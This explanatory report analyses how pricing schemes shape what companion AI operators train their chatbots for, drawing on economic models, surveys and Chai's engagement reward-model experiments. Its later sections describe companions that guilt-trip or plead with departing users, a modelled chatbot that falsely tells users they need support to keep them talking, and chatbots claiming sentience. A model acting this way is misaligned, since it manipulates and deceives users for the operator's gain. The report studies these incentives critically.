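# How Per-Message Pricing Shapes What Companion AI Operators Train For

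## Companion AI and the ways operators charge for it

Companion AI usually means chatbots that companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, rather than for getting tasks done. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid. A user picks or designs a character, gives it a personality and a history, and then exchanges messages with it, sometimes for years. The operator is the company that runs the app, sets its prices and chooses or trains its model. Some operators charge a monthly fee and some show advertisements. Others use per-message pricing, charging for each message, usually through credits that the user buys in advance. An operator that earns money from every further message has a reason to build a companion that people find hard to stop talking to, though it may not act on that reason.

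General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can also serve as companions. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) separates "companion-native" platforms, where the bond is the product, from general systems, which people began using for companionship on their own. This distinction depends on what the company sells, but surveys of what people do cover both kinds of system. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users had used a language model for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI. The qualifying purposes were broad and included entertaining oneself, which 66% of the group had done, while 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

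The polling firm Verasight reported in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) that 35% of 1,000 American adults surveyed had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a companion app, so some may have had ChatGPT in mind. Teenagers reported more use in a 2025 survey for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which Digital Journal covered. In that survey, 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once.

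### Why each reply costs the operator money

Most software costs its maker very little each time someone uses it. A chat app costs more because a large model has to compute every reply afresh on expensive chips, which the operator either rents or pays another company to run. The inference cost is what the operator pays for the computing behind one reply. *Character.AI*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra, reports that inference is the company's largest expense, at millions of dollars a month, and that infrastructure costs rise with users' activity and not with revenue. Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform in early 2024, and most of what they did there was free.

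The cost of a reply depends on how many tokens (short words or pieces of words) the model processes. The conversation history counts toward that cost along with the new message and the reply, as the general AI service PlugClaw explains in *What are credits*. A chat model retains nothing between replies on its own, so the app has to resend the earlier conversation at every turn. If each exchange adds *k* tokens and the app always sends the whole history, the *n*th reply involves about *nk* tokens, and a conversation of *n* exchanges involves about *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. Doubling the length of a long conversation therefore roughly quadruples the total number of tokens. Operators limit this growth by sending only the recent part of a conversation, with or without a summary of the rest, which is one reason companions forget things.

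The margin per message is the income from one more message minus its inference cost. Its size and sign depend on how the operator charges.

### Four ways of charging

The simplest arrangement is a flat subscription. Character.AI's paid plan costs $9.99 a month, according to Sacra. That matches the top of the price range in App Pricing Lab's *Character AI*, a copy of the app's App Store data from May 2026. Subscribers get faster replies, priority at busy times and features such as voice calls, and they pay nothing extra for each message.

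Under per-message pricing, each exchange draws on a prepaid balance. The small operator Affiny charges one coin for an ordinary message and three for a longer, richer reply. LoveyDovey, another companion app, calls its credits "Jam". A user's review in the App Store listing *Magical AI Chat Where Dreams Become Reality* complains that the ten free Jam users get each day cover only about two chats, depending on the mode.

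Operators often charge for only part of the service. Sacra's *Wrtn* describes a Korean company whose storytelling apps charge credits for every message. Yet Wrtn's App Store listing for one of those apps, *크랙* (Crack in English), promises unlimited free chat with no advertisements. Both can be true if Crack works like Wrtn's North American app, whose store text in AppGoblin's *OOC* offers free, unlimited chat only on the basic model and in one mode. Bizhankook's *Can 'Character Chatting' Where You Talk and Play Games with AI Succeed in Monetization?*, a Korean news report from early 2025, describes an early version of this split. Wrtn had kept ordinary chat free on a small, cheap model and charged for "Superchat", which ran on a much stronger one. In such apps, users who run out of credits can keep talking, but the companion writes less well.

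Advertising lets operators earn money from users' attention without charging them. According to Sacra, Character.AI has sold space in its social feed to brands such as Yelp and Webtoon. Some operators tie ads directly to the conversation. One App Store reviewer of an AI role-play game describes watching an ad to earn 50 or 60 gems, which last for six or seven messages before the next ad, though this is only one player's report.

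Many operators mix these methods, and Storychat, a character-chat app, uses all of them. On its older *Membership Plans* page, Storychat lists a Silver plan at $7.99 a month and a Gold plan at $24.99, and promises Gold members no more separate charges. The company has since replaced "unlimited" chat on its better models with a weekly allowance. According to its *Existing-Subscriber Migration FAQ*, new subscribers pay more than before, while existing subscribers keep their old price and get a 30% larger allowance than new ones. Gold members get five times the Silver allowance, and Platinum members get twenty times. Members who use up their weekly allowance can spend "Story Points", the app's credits, or switch to a free default model. Storychat also lists ad removal as a benefit of its plans.

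For a Storychat subscriber, a message on a premium model costs nothing extra early in the week but may cost points by the end of it. This complicates sorting apps into types and comparing them, because the price that affects an operator's incentives is the price of the next message, which can vary within one app from user to user and from day to day.

### By the message, by the minute, by length

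Operators who charge for use also have to choose a unit. Under a flat charge per message, a user pays once for one long answer to one long question, but five times if the same material is spread over five short exchanges. Charging by length would bring the costs of the two conversations closer together. Charging by the minute makes sense for voice, where turns are hard to count. Affiny charges 30 coins for a minute of voice, the same as for thirty ordinary messages.

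Straico, a general AI service rather than a companion app, compares charging by the word with a flat charge per message in *Exciting news pricing per message is here*. With 200-word messages on one particular model, charging by the word costs the user about 5 coins for the first message, 10 for the second and 15 for the third, because the conversation history keeps growing. The flat charge is 19.5 coins per message. If this pattern continues, charging by the word costs more than the flat rate from the fourth message, and the total for the conversation is higher from the seventh. Charging by length passes the rising cost of a long conversation on to the user, while a flat charge leaves it with the operator, who gains on short conversations and may lose on long ones.

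Storychat charges by the message, but the amount follows the operator's computing costs fairly closely. *Story Points & Costs* explains that the app makes one deduction per exchange, covering both the user's message and the reply. The deduction grows with the length of the reply, the amount of conversation the character keeps in memory and the amount of background written for the character.

### In-app currency

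Credits, coins, gems, Jam and Story Points are all in-app currencies, which users buy with real money and spend inside the app. Storychat likens its points to a rechargeable transit card. Users pay money only when they top up, then spend the balance over many later uses. To work out what a message costs in dollars, a user has to divide the price of a credit pack by the number of credits in it, then multiply by the number of credits the message used. PlugClaw makes this easy by fixing the rate at 100 credits to the dollar. Storychat also helps by showing an estimated cost before the user sends a message, though a user who is thinking in points still has to convert them to dollars.

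Free grants further obscure what users pay, because users didn't buy part of their balance. Replika gives users coins each time they reach a new level with their companion, and rewards them for opening the app each day, with a special gift on the seventh. It also sells gems, which users can spend in its store or convert into coins. Sacra's description of Replika as "subscription-only" overlooks these gems. Rolet AI, a small operator, describes two balances in *Energy, Coins, and Subscriptions*. Character replies use up "energy", which refills with time, so a user who runs short can wait instead of paying. Coins pay for media, at about 4 for an image and 28 for a video.

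In-app currency is different from per-message pricing. Replika's gems, for example, buy items from a store. In-app currency also makes it easier to lose track of spending, and some people may spend more as a result. The operators' help pages describe how the currency works but offer no evidence about its effect on spending.

### Words for use and spending

Engagement is how much people use an app, measured by messages sent, time spent and length of conversations. Retention is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after they start. In KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*, an employee of one Chinese operator recalled that second-day retention was 50% during a marketing push but soon fell back to 20% or 30%, meaning that most new users were gone by the second day.

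Heavy use refers only to the amount. Use is compulsive when a person has tried or wished to cut back but cannot, and it harms the rest of their life. Someone who writes fantasy stories with a chatbot for three hours every evening, enjoys it and stops when friends visit is a heavy user. Someone who does half as much, but loses sleep over it and has deleted the app four times, may be a compulsive user. Operators' logs record hours and messages but seldom the wish to stop, so researchers generally have to ask people about it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of the companion users it surveyed said their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 20% said they had used AI to assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent. Neither answer establishes compulsive use, and most of these people were using ChatGPT.

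Heavy spenders, whom the games industry calls "whales", are the small group of customers who pay far more than the rest. A flat subscription charges every user the same, but under per-message pricing heavy users and heavy spenders tend to be the same people, which makes records of video game spending relevant. Many free games sell in-app currency, and many sell loot boxes, which are paid items whose contents are decided by chance ("gacha" is the Japanese form). A paid reply from a companion resembles a loot box only loosely. The buyer knows that a reply will come, but not how good it will be. Critics of both products often speak of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interest for the operator's benefit.

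### How an operator changes a model's behavior

Operators can change how a companion behaves in several ways. The cheapest is to write instructions that the app sends to the model before every conversation, which might, for example, tell it to end each reply with a question. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen conversations until its replies resemble them. An operator can also train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies, perhaps by how likely the user is to write back. It then uses the scores to pick the best of several candidate replies or to train the chatbot itself. It can also run a live test, randomly assigning users to the current version or a changed one and comparing what the two groups do. Not every operator can use all of these methods freely. Sacra reports that Character.AI now builds on open models from Meta, DeepSeek and others.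 Operators can retrain open models as they like. Wrtn relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and can train them only as far as those companies allow.

Whether these methods favor compulsive use depends on the measure the operator uses to pick the winning version. An operator could use the same live test to find the version that users are happiest, a month later, to have talked to. Suppose one version of a companion lets a conversation end when the user says good night, and another asks one more question and often gets an answer. The second version produces more messages. An operator with a flat subscription has to pay for the extra replies, an operator that sells credits can charge for them, and an operator that sells advertising gains time to show another ad. Does the pricing model change which version the operator keeps?

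## What each way of charging rewards an operator for

How much an operator earns from a companion that asks one more question at good night depends on what the next message is worth. Let *m* be the number of messages a user sends in a month, counting each message together with its reply. The operator cannot set *m* directly, but the model's behavior affects it. Let *p* be the price per message, *c* the inference cost of a reply, *F* the monthly subscription fee and *a* the advertising income per message. Leaving out fixed costs such as salaries, the monthly profit from one user is:

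| Way of charging | Monthly profit per user | Value of one more message |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | (*p* − *c*)*m* | *p* − *c* |
| Flat subscription | *F* − *cm*, while the user stays | −*c* |
| Advertising | (*a* − *c*)*m* | *a* − *c* |

Under a subscription, each additional message adds to the operator's costs without adding revenue. With per-message pricing or advertising, an additional message raises profit only if the price charged or the advertising income exceeds the cost of the computing.

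Character.AI is close to the subscription case because it charges a flat monthly fee while its costs rise with use. RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app developers, notes that the heaviest users of an AI app during a free trial are also the most expensive to serve. How strongly this expense discourages an operator from encouraging heavy use depends on *c*, and Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that one optimization in January 2026 halved Character.AI's cost per token. As *c* approaches zero, a subscription operator loses almost nothing on an extra message, while a per-message operator keeps almost all of *p*.

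### An invented example

Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 90 send 100 messages a month each and ten send 3,000 each. Each message costs the operator $0.008 in computing. The operator could charge users $0.02 per message, sell them a subscription for $10 a month, or earn $0.01 per message from advertising. These numbers are invented.

The operator then tries a clingier model, which objects when users try to leave. The light users ignore the objections, but the heavy users go from 3,000 to 4,500 messages a month.

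| | Original model | Clinging model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | 39,000 | 54,000 | +15,000 |
| Heavy users' share of messages | 77% | 83% | +6 points |
| Profit, per-message pricing | $468 | $648 | +$180 |
| Profit, flat subscription | $688 | $568 | −$120 |
| Profit, advertising | $78 | $108 | +$30 |

The direction of each change matters more than the levels, which depend on the prices chosen and on the unrealistic assumption that people talk equally often whether or not they pay per message. Under per-message pricing, a heavy user's monthly bill rises from $60 to $90, while a light user still pays $2. An operator that looked only at the average would see messages per user rise from 390 to 540 and might conclude that users generally preferred the new model, although 90% of them had not changed their behavior.

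Under the subscription, a light user brings in $9.20 a month after computing costs. The operator loses $14 a month on a heavy user with the original model and $26 with the clinging one, because the fee covers only 1,250 messages. The subscription operator would therefore reject the clinging model unless that model also kept more than 13 light subscribers who would otherwise have left.

The constant prices and costs in this example are simplifications. Heavy users often get volume discounts, and Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* finds that large customers of AI services often pay less per token than small ones. If heavy users in the example paid 1.5 cents per message, the operator's margin on them would fall from 1.2 cents to 0.7 cents, but the operator would still have a reason to want more messages. Costs vary too, and late messages in a long session may cost the operator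 more than a flat price brings in.

Subscriptions are also rarely unlimited. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) observes that consumer AI plans sell a limited amount of use over a rolling period for a flat fee, with larger allowances at higher fees. Suppose the $10 plan stopped at 1,000 messages. A heavy user could then cost the operator at most $8, and a more clinging model could not raise that maximum. But it could make the user more frustrated at the limit and more willing to buy a bigger plan or extra credits. Storychat, for example, sells points to members who have used up their weekly allowance, so the incentives of per-message pricing return once the allowance runs out.

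Heavy users may push operators toward metering, or charging by use. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of pricing across AI companies in general, lists unprofitable heavy users on flat plans as one source of pressure to charge in other ways. It found pure metering on 41% of the pricing pages it could observe in September 2026, more than any other method. It also warns that metering has no built-in limit on what a customer spends, and recommends that sellers offer budget alerts and caps.

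### What the unit of charge predicts

An operator that bills by the message earns most from conversations with many short turns. It could train the companion to tell a scene one paragraph at a time and wait for the user to say "go on". At the example's price, four replies earn 8 cents instead of the 2 cents earned by one. Resending the history adds some computing cost, but short replies cost less to generate.

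Billing by the amount of text rewards longer replies and removes the gain from splitting a scene into more messages. Companies that sell access to language models commonly bill by the token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a provider's profit rises with the number of tokens it reports, and that users cannot check the number. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a provider whose model wrote "Damascus" as two tokens could report four and charge double. The researchers propose charging by the character, so that the split doesn't affect the price. Their analysis treats the text as fixed, though, and a provider paid by the character would still earn more from a wordier answer.

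Some of the billed text may never reach the user. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) notes that services priced by the token can charge for a model's internal reasoning and for candidate replies the app generates and discards. A companion operator that generated eight replies and sent only the one its reward model scored highest could, in principle, bill for all eight. The user might still get good value, since the chosen reply would probably be better than a single attempt. The paper therefore treats when metering supports more computation and when that computation improves welfare as separate questions.

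An operator that bills voice calls by the minute earns more when its companion talks slowly. At Affiny's rate of 30 coins a minute, a companion that took six minutes to say what it could say in five would bring in 180 coins instead of 150. This prediction rests on arithmetic alone. Users can hear a companion stalling, just as they can see a padded reply, and may go elsewhere.

### Whether a meter makes people hold back

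Charging for each message discourages use, but the example assumed that people would send as many messages as they do when they don't pay for each one. The discouragement comes partly from the discomfort of parting with money, whatever the sum, which psychologists call the "pain of paying". Someone who feels a small loss with every message may keep a conversation short, so per-message pricing could protect users from the overuse it gives the operator a reason to encourage.

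An experiment on social media gives some idea of how much a price can matter. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and measured their phone use with an app. For three weeks, they paid people in one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media and a few similar apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, according to their later account for policymakers, *Digital addiction* (2026). Giving up $2.50 to scroll for an hour is, in economic terms, close to paying $2.50 for the hour. Someone sending two short messages a minute at 2 cents each would pay $2.40 an hour, so the charges in the invented example are large enough to change behavior if people notice them.

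Operators partly control whether users notice the price of a message. Participants in the experiment knew they were earning real dollars by staying off their phones. A companion user who bought 1,000 coins last week has already felt the payment, and may hardly notice that a reply used three of them. A per-message operator therefore has reason both to make the price of a message less noticeable and to make the companion harder to leave. Even where charging per message lowers the total number of messages, each additional one still earns the operator *p* − *c*.

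Many people prefer a flat rate even when it costs them more. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less by the visit. They may have disliked paying for each use, but DellaVigna and Malmendier consider overconfidence a more likely explanation, because members expected to go 9.5 times a month and went about 4.2 times.

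A gym visit takes effort now and brings benefits later, so people tend to go less often than they planned. A companion AI gives pleasure now, while the lost sleep or neglected friends come later. People may therefore talk to it more than they planned, just as participants in the social media experiment underestimated their future use. If they paid per message, their bills would be higher than they expected when they signed up.

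The gym study also shows a drawback of flat fees. A gym profits most from members who pay and stay home, and members let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. A companion operator that charges a flat fee likewise gains from a subscriber who has lost interest and forgotten to cancel. The flat fee removes the reward for extra messages but gives the operator no particular reason to care whether the user is well.

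### Losing users and keeping them

Clinging may also drive people away. Some of the companions studied in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) plead with users who say goodbye or try to make them feel guilty. This might get the operator ten more messages that night but lose it the customer a month later. How much this restrains an operator depends on how many customers leave. If a fixed share *d* of users leaves each month, the average user stays for 1/*d* months, and an operator that charges per message earns a total of (*p* − *c*)*m*/*d* from them.

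In the invented example, a heavy user brings in $36 a month under per-message pricing. If 10% of heavy users leave each month, each is worth $360 over their stay. The clinging model raises the monthly figure to $54, so the operator earns more per heavy user as long as fewer than 15% leave each month. The risk of losing customers limits how unpleasant the companion can be, but a good deal of clinging can still be profitable. An operator could also look for the heaviest use that people will tolerate. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), which builds a simulator of compulsive video watching mainly to help reduce it, points out that companies could use the same tool to keep adults coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout".

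Retention matters to subscription operators too. A light subscriber who brings in $9.20 a month is worth $92 if 10% leave each month and $115 if only 8% do. Anything that makes people reluctant to cancel, including emotional attachment, raises profit. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues on these grounds that attachment combined with a subscription creates an economic incentive that an operator could exploit, even when the product is an assistant for practical work. The paper also states that more messages and deeper dependence bring in more revenue on platforms such as Character.AI. The claim about dependence is more plausible, because a dependent user is less likely to cancel, than the claim about messages, which is hard to reconcile with Sacra's account of a company whose costs rise with every chat.

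So a subscription operator's ideal customer is strongly attached but talks little. In the example, without a cap on use, the operator would be better off if all ten heavy users left. It might gain from a companion that stays quiet most of the week but reminds users who are about to cancel how much history they share with it. This would exploit attachment without adding many messages, and a study that counted only messages or minutes would miss it.

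Advertising also complicates retention. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) mathematically models a user who builds up good experiences from replies without ads and irritation from replies with them. It assumes that good experiences make people stay and that irritation makes them leave for good. A user buys a subscription once their good experiences pass a threshold that depends on the price and on how many ads they have seen. An ad-supported message thus earns *a* − *c* today but risks losing the user, and an ad-free message that earns nothing today can still pay off by turning someone into a subscriber. An operator with a free tier may therefore want more free conversation even when every reply loses money.

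### Habit and self-control

So far the example has treated each month's messages as independent of the last month's. If talking to a companion is habit-forming, each extra message eventually leads to further ones, say *h* of them. The extra message is then worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *h*) to a per-message operator but costs a subscription operator who keeps the user *c*(1 + *h*), so habit widens the difference between the two ways of charging.

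Allcott and colleagues designed their experiment to separate habit from lack of self-control. Habit formation means that using something now increases future use. People have a self-control problem when they use something more than they had planned to. The researchers used the $2.50 payments to test for habit. Six weeks after the payments ended, the people who had received them were still using social media 12 minutes a day (about 8%) less than the control group.

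To test self-control, the researchers gave another group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply decide to scroll less. From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

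Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. If companion use follows the same pattern, an operator that charges by use would earn the most extra money from that second group.

The study's results may not apply to companion AI. Its participants answered Facebook advertisements in 2020, early in the pandemic, and used feeds and videos, which have no character that appears to know the user. They also had guidance in setting their limits, so a tool that users must find in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

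*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study, carried out in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for taking such matters to an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for taking them to a person fell by 10.3%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics. This resembles habit formation, since past use altered what people wanted next. But the study measured stated preferences, which are weaker evidence than behavior. The change in preference is also not evidence about self-control, because people may be content with it.

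### When the operator chooses how addictive to be

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) build a mathematical model in which each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. Making it more addictive lowers the benefit of joining but makes each further minute more attractive to users who have joined. Habit can produce both effects, because people who get used to a service need more time on it to feel as good as before. In the model, users foresee this when they decide whether to join, but after joining they respond only to how attractive the next minute is.

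A platform that earns money from attention, such as through advertising, earns more when users spend more time on it. A monopolist therefore makes the service more addictive until the user is only just willing to join. Ichihashi and Kim plot an example in which *t* is the time spent and *d* now stands for addictiveness. The user's benefit is 1 − e^−(*t* − *d*), and the value of the time they give up is 0.5*t*. With no addictiveness, the user would spend 0.69 units of time and end up 0.15 units better off. The monopolist raises *d* to 0.31, and the user spends 1.00 unit of time and ends up no better off than if they hadn't joined.

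If platforms instead charge a fixed price for joining, they gain nothing from extra time, and in the model they all choose zero addictiveness. This is the formal case that flat subscriptions lead to less addictive products, but users are not necessarily better off. A monopolist sets the price high enough to take the entire 0.15. Ichihashi and Kim show that when users divide a fixed amount of time among two or more platforms, they do better with free, addictive services than with paid services that are not addictive. A user who drops one free service can spend the time on its rival, where extra minutes are especially attractive, so each service has to offer more to keep people.

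Ichihashi and Kim leave out prices that depend on use, but their example is simple enough to extend. If an operator with a monopoly and no computing costs charges *r* per unit of time, the user's cost per unit rises to 0.5 + *r*. If the operator again chooses the highest addictiveness at which the user will still join, the user spends 1/(0.5 + *r*) − 1 units of time. The operator's revenue, *r* times that amount, is greatest when *r* is about 0.21.

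| How a monopolist earns money | Addictiveness chosen | User's time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price for joining | 0 | 0.69 |
| Price per unit of time | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Advertising, free to the user | 0.31 | 1.00 |

In this example, charging by use leads the operator to make the service somewhat addictive, yet people use it less than they would use a harmless service at a fixed price, because the charge reduces use more than the addictive design increases it. A regulator who looked only at hours of use would rank per-use pricing as the safest of the three, even though the fixed price would be preferable on design alone. The numbers depend on the formulas chosen for costs and benefits, and a user who failed to foresee the effects of joining would be easier to exploit.

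The monopolist in the example also earns less by charging for use (0.09) than by charging a fixed price (0.15). One reason an operator might still charge for use is that real users differ, and a fixed price low enough for light users gives up most of what heavy users would pay. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) offers another reason, based on what buyers fail to foresee. In its model, a firm sets a fixed fee, a price for the first unit and a price for the second, and consuming the first unit makes people want the second more. If buyers foresee this, the firm does best by selling each unit at cost and taking its profit through the fixed fee. For a companion app, that would mean setting *p* equal to *c*, so an extra message would add nothing to the operator's profit.

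If buyers don't foresee the habit, the firm's best plan is what the paper calls "bargain then rip-off", which sells the first units below cost and later ones above it. The higher price doesn't deter these buyers from signing up, because they don't expect to want many units. If an operator charges for messages this way, it profits from the ones users didn't expect to send. A free daily allowance followed by paid credits, as on LoveyDovey, has the same structure, though an operator could offer free messages simply to let people try the product.

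How much harm this does depends on the habit. Triviza finds that when the habit mostly adds to people's enjoyment, they undervalue the contract at first and end up better off than they expected, so the firm cannot exploit them. When the habit mostly harms them, they overvalue the contract and the firm can exploit them. The firm in this model sets prices but cannot change the product. An operator that could also retrain its companion would have a reason to strengthen any habit its users failed to foresee. This inference combines Triviza's result with Ichihashi and Kim's, and appears in neither paper.

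### A companion that profits from worry

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models how an operator might train a companion chatbot to tell users that they are in a bad state. Users don't know whether they need emotional support, but the chatbot can detect it. During training, the developer decides how often the chatbot will say this to users who need support and to users who don't. The chatbot's reward is 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 if not. Users keep talking only if they think they are likely enough to need support.

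Suppose 20% of users need support, and users keep talking only if they believe there is at least a 50% chance that they need it. With no information, nobody would talk. The most profitable chatbot tells everyone who needs support that they need it, and also tells a quarter of the users who are fine the same thing. Out of 100 users, 20 are correctly told they need support and 20 are falsely told so. Anyone who is told this has a 50% chance of needing support, which is just enough to keep them talking. The chatbot therefore keeps 40 users instead of the 20 it would keep by telling the truth, even though users know how often it lies.

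Under the payoffs Pahuja and colleagues use, the deception leaves users worse off than a fully honest chatbot would. With an honest chatbot, the 20 people who need support would talk, the other 80 would get on with their evening, and the average payoff would be 0.5. With the deceptive one it is 0.4, a fifth less. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not make users worse off, which is true compared with a chatbot that gives no information, since the average payoff is then also 0.4. But they treat a fully honest chatbot as no better than one that gives no information.

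The model does not include a price. Its chatbot earns more whenever a conversation continues, which fits an operator that sells messages or advertising. For an operator that charges a flat fee for unlimited messages, the 20 unnecessary conversations would be an expense, unless a worried user was also less likely to cancel.

### When more messages mean a better product

People also talk more to a companion that is funnier, remembers what they said last week or writes better stories. Each of these improvements raises *m*, so a per-message operator profits from it just as it profits from clinging. Ichihashi and Kim consider such features, which make a service both more worth joining and more attractive to spend time on. Quality and attention then don't conflict, and competition for attention leads to better services. Per-message pricing may even favor these improvements more than a flat fee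 does, because an operator paid by the message recovers the cost of a longer memory each time someone uses it.

Overuse and real benefit can also come from the same product. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in lost welfare, while individual platforms provide them with $50 billion to over $300 billion in value. The economists distinguish engaging features from addictive ones by what people would choose in advance. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive if people use it in the moment but would have chosen beforehand not to have it. An operator could apply this test by letting users decide on Sunday whether their companion may try to keep them talking on weeknights. If many of the users who sent the most messages switched the behavior off, the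 extra messages it had produced would be poor evidence that they liked it.

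## Training experiments that used engagement as the target

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research made its companion app, Chai, more engaging by using logs of which users wrote back. Operators already have these logs, whereas asking users in advance how they want their companion to behave takes effort. The study is old by the field's standards and used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels because ordinary chat data made it bland. But the method works with any chatbot that can write several replies to the same message.

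### Turning users' actions into labels

A reward model learns from examples labeled good or bad. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from users' existing behavior.

The main label was continuation, which counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages. With *K* = 1, only the last reply in a conversation was a negative example. With *K* = 2, the last two were negative, so a conversation with ten replies produced eight positive examples and two negative ones. Chai tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best.

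Chai also recorded whether users asked for a different version of a reply, and treated the reply as good if they didn't. A third label came from one-to-four-star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The ratings were less informative because 84% were four stars.

These labels record what users did but not why. If a user stops because dinner is ready, the last two replies count as failures. Replies that upset a user count as successes if they keep the user writing at 2 a.m.

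Chai used the labels to train reward models based on GPT-2, an older language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Each reward model took the recent conversation and a possible reply as input and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a positive label. For each user message, the chatbot wrote *N* replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N* selection. Chai normally used *N* = 4. This method changes what users see without changing the chatbot. Suppose one of four replies to "good night" asks about tomorrow's job interview. If past users tended to answer such questions, the reward model will give that reply a higher score, even though nobody at Chai told the chatbot to keep people talking.

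Choosing from more replies made conversations longer still. Going from four to eight added 6.9%, and going from four to 16 added 13.6%. But eight replies cost twice as much to generate as four, and longer waits shortened conversations, by 3% for an artificial delay of one second. Chai therefore stayed with four.

### Longer conversations and returning users

The training data came from 50 million partial conversations. Each ended with a reply from the chatbot, and the data included how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for another version of the reply, and any rating they gave. In each live test, Chai compared the average length of conversations with and without the reward model, usually over a twelve-hour period. If a reward model beat the previous best, Chai ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and followed them for 30 days.

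Chai trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase in examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. For an operator using this method, a large store of users' conversations may therefore be more useful than a bigger reward model.

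The study's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer. The largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, from a test that also switched to a better chatbot. That switch alone lengthened conversations by 16%.

One 30-day test compared three versions of the label. The first two result columns below come from Irvine and colleagues. The last column multiplies them to estimate the change in total messages on day 30, assuming users who return have as many conversations as before.

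| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 | Estimated total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% | +39% |
| The user does not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% | +29% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% | +52% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would have remained without a reward model, a 30% gain in retention means that 13% remained.

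The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back. An operator that charged per message and had to choose between the first two labels would earn more from continuation, which produces more messages in total. A subscription operator would do better with the second label, which keeps more customers and generates fewer replies. Among the published experiments, this result is the clearest sign that pricing could affect which label an operator prefers, though Chai did not set out to test that.

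The combined label looks best for both operators if computing is cheap. But if computing took more than about a quarter of subscription revenue, the extra messages would cost a subscription operator more than the extra subscribers brought in, so it would prefer the second label. That threshold is rough because each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points.

Chai did not charge per message. Users without its premium service could send at most 70 messages a day, and Chai's data show a spike in conversations of 70 messages because so many users spent their whole allowance in one conversation. A more engaging chatbot would bring more users to the limit, giving them a reason to pay. The study does not report whether sales rose.

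### Long conversations supply most of the examples

Each conversation entered Chai's data once for every reply from the chatbot, so longer conversations supplied more examples. If half the messages came from the chatbot, a conversation of ten messages produced five examples and one of 5,000 produced 2,500. Of the 531,044 conversations that Chai recorded on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000.

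Out of every 1,000 conversations, the shortest 500 contained at most 5,000 messages in total, and the longest one alone contained more than that. The longest 12 together contained at least twice as many messages as the shortest 500. Unless an operator corrects for this, a reward model learns far more from people who talk for hours than from people who try the app and leave. Irvine and colleagues describe no such correction.

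The continuation label skews the data further. With *K* = 2, a conversation with five replies produces three successes and two failures, while one with 2,500 replies produces 2,498 successes and two failures. Almost everything the chatbot wrote to its heaviest users is therefore labeled a success.

The effect on the chatbot is harder to predict. The reward model compares several replies to the same message, so recognizing a heavy user does not by itself change which reply scores highest. But the model learned what keeps people in a conversation mostly from the users who stayed longest.

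*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and invite such replies. A reward model trained on continuation could still learn from the correlation alone to score those replies highly.

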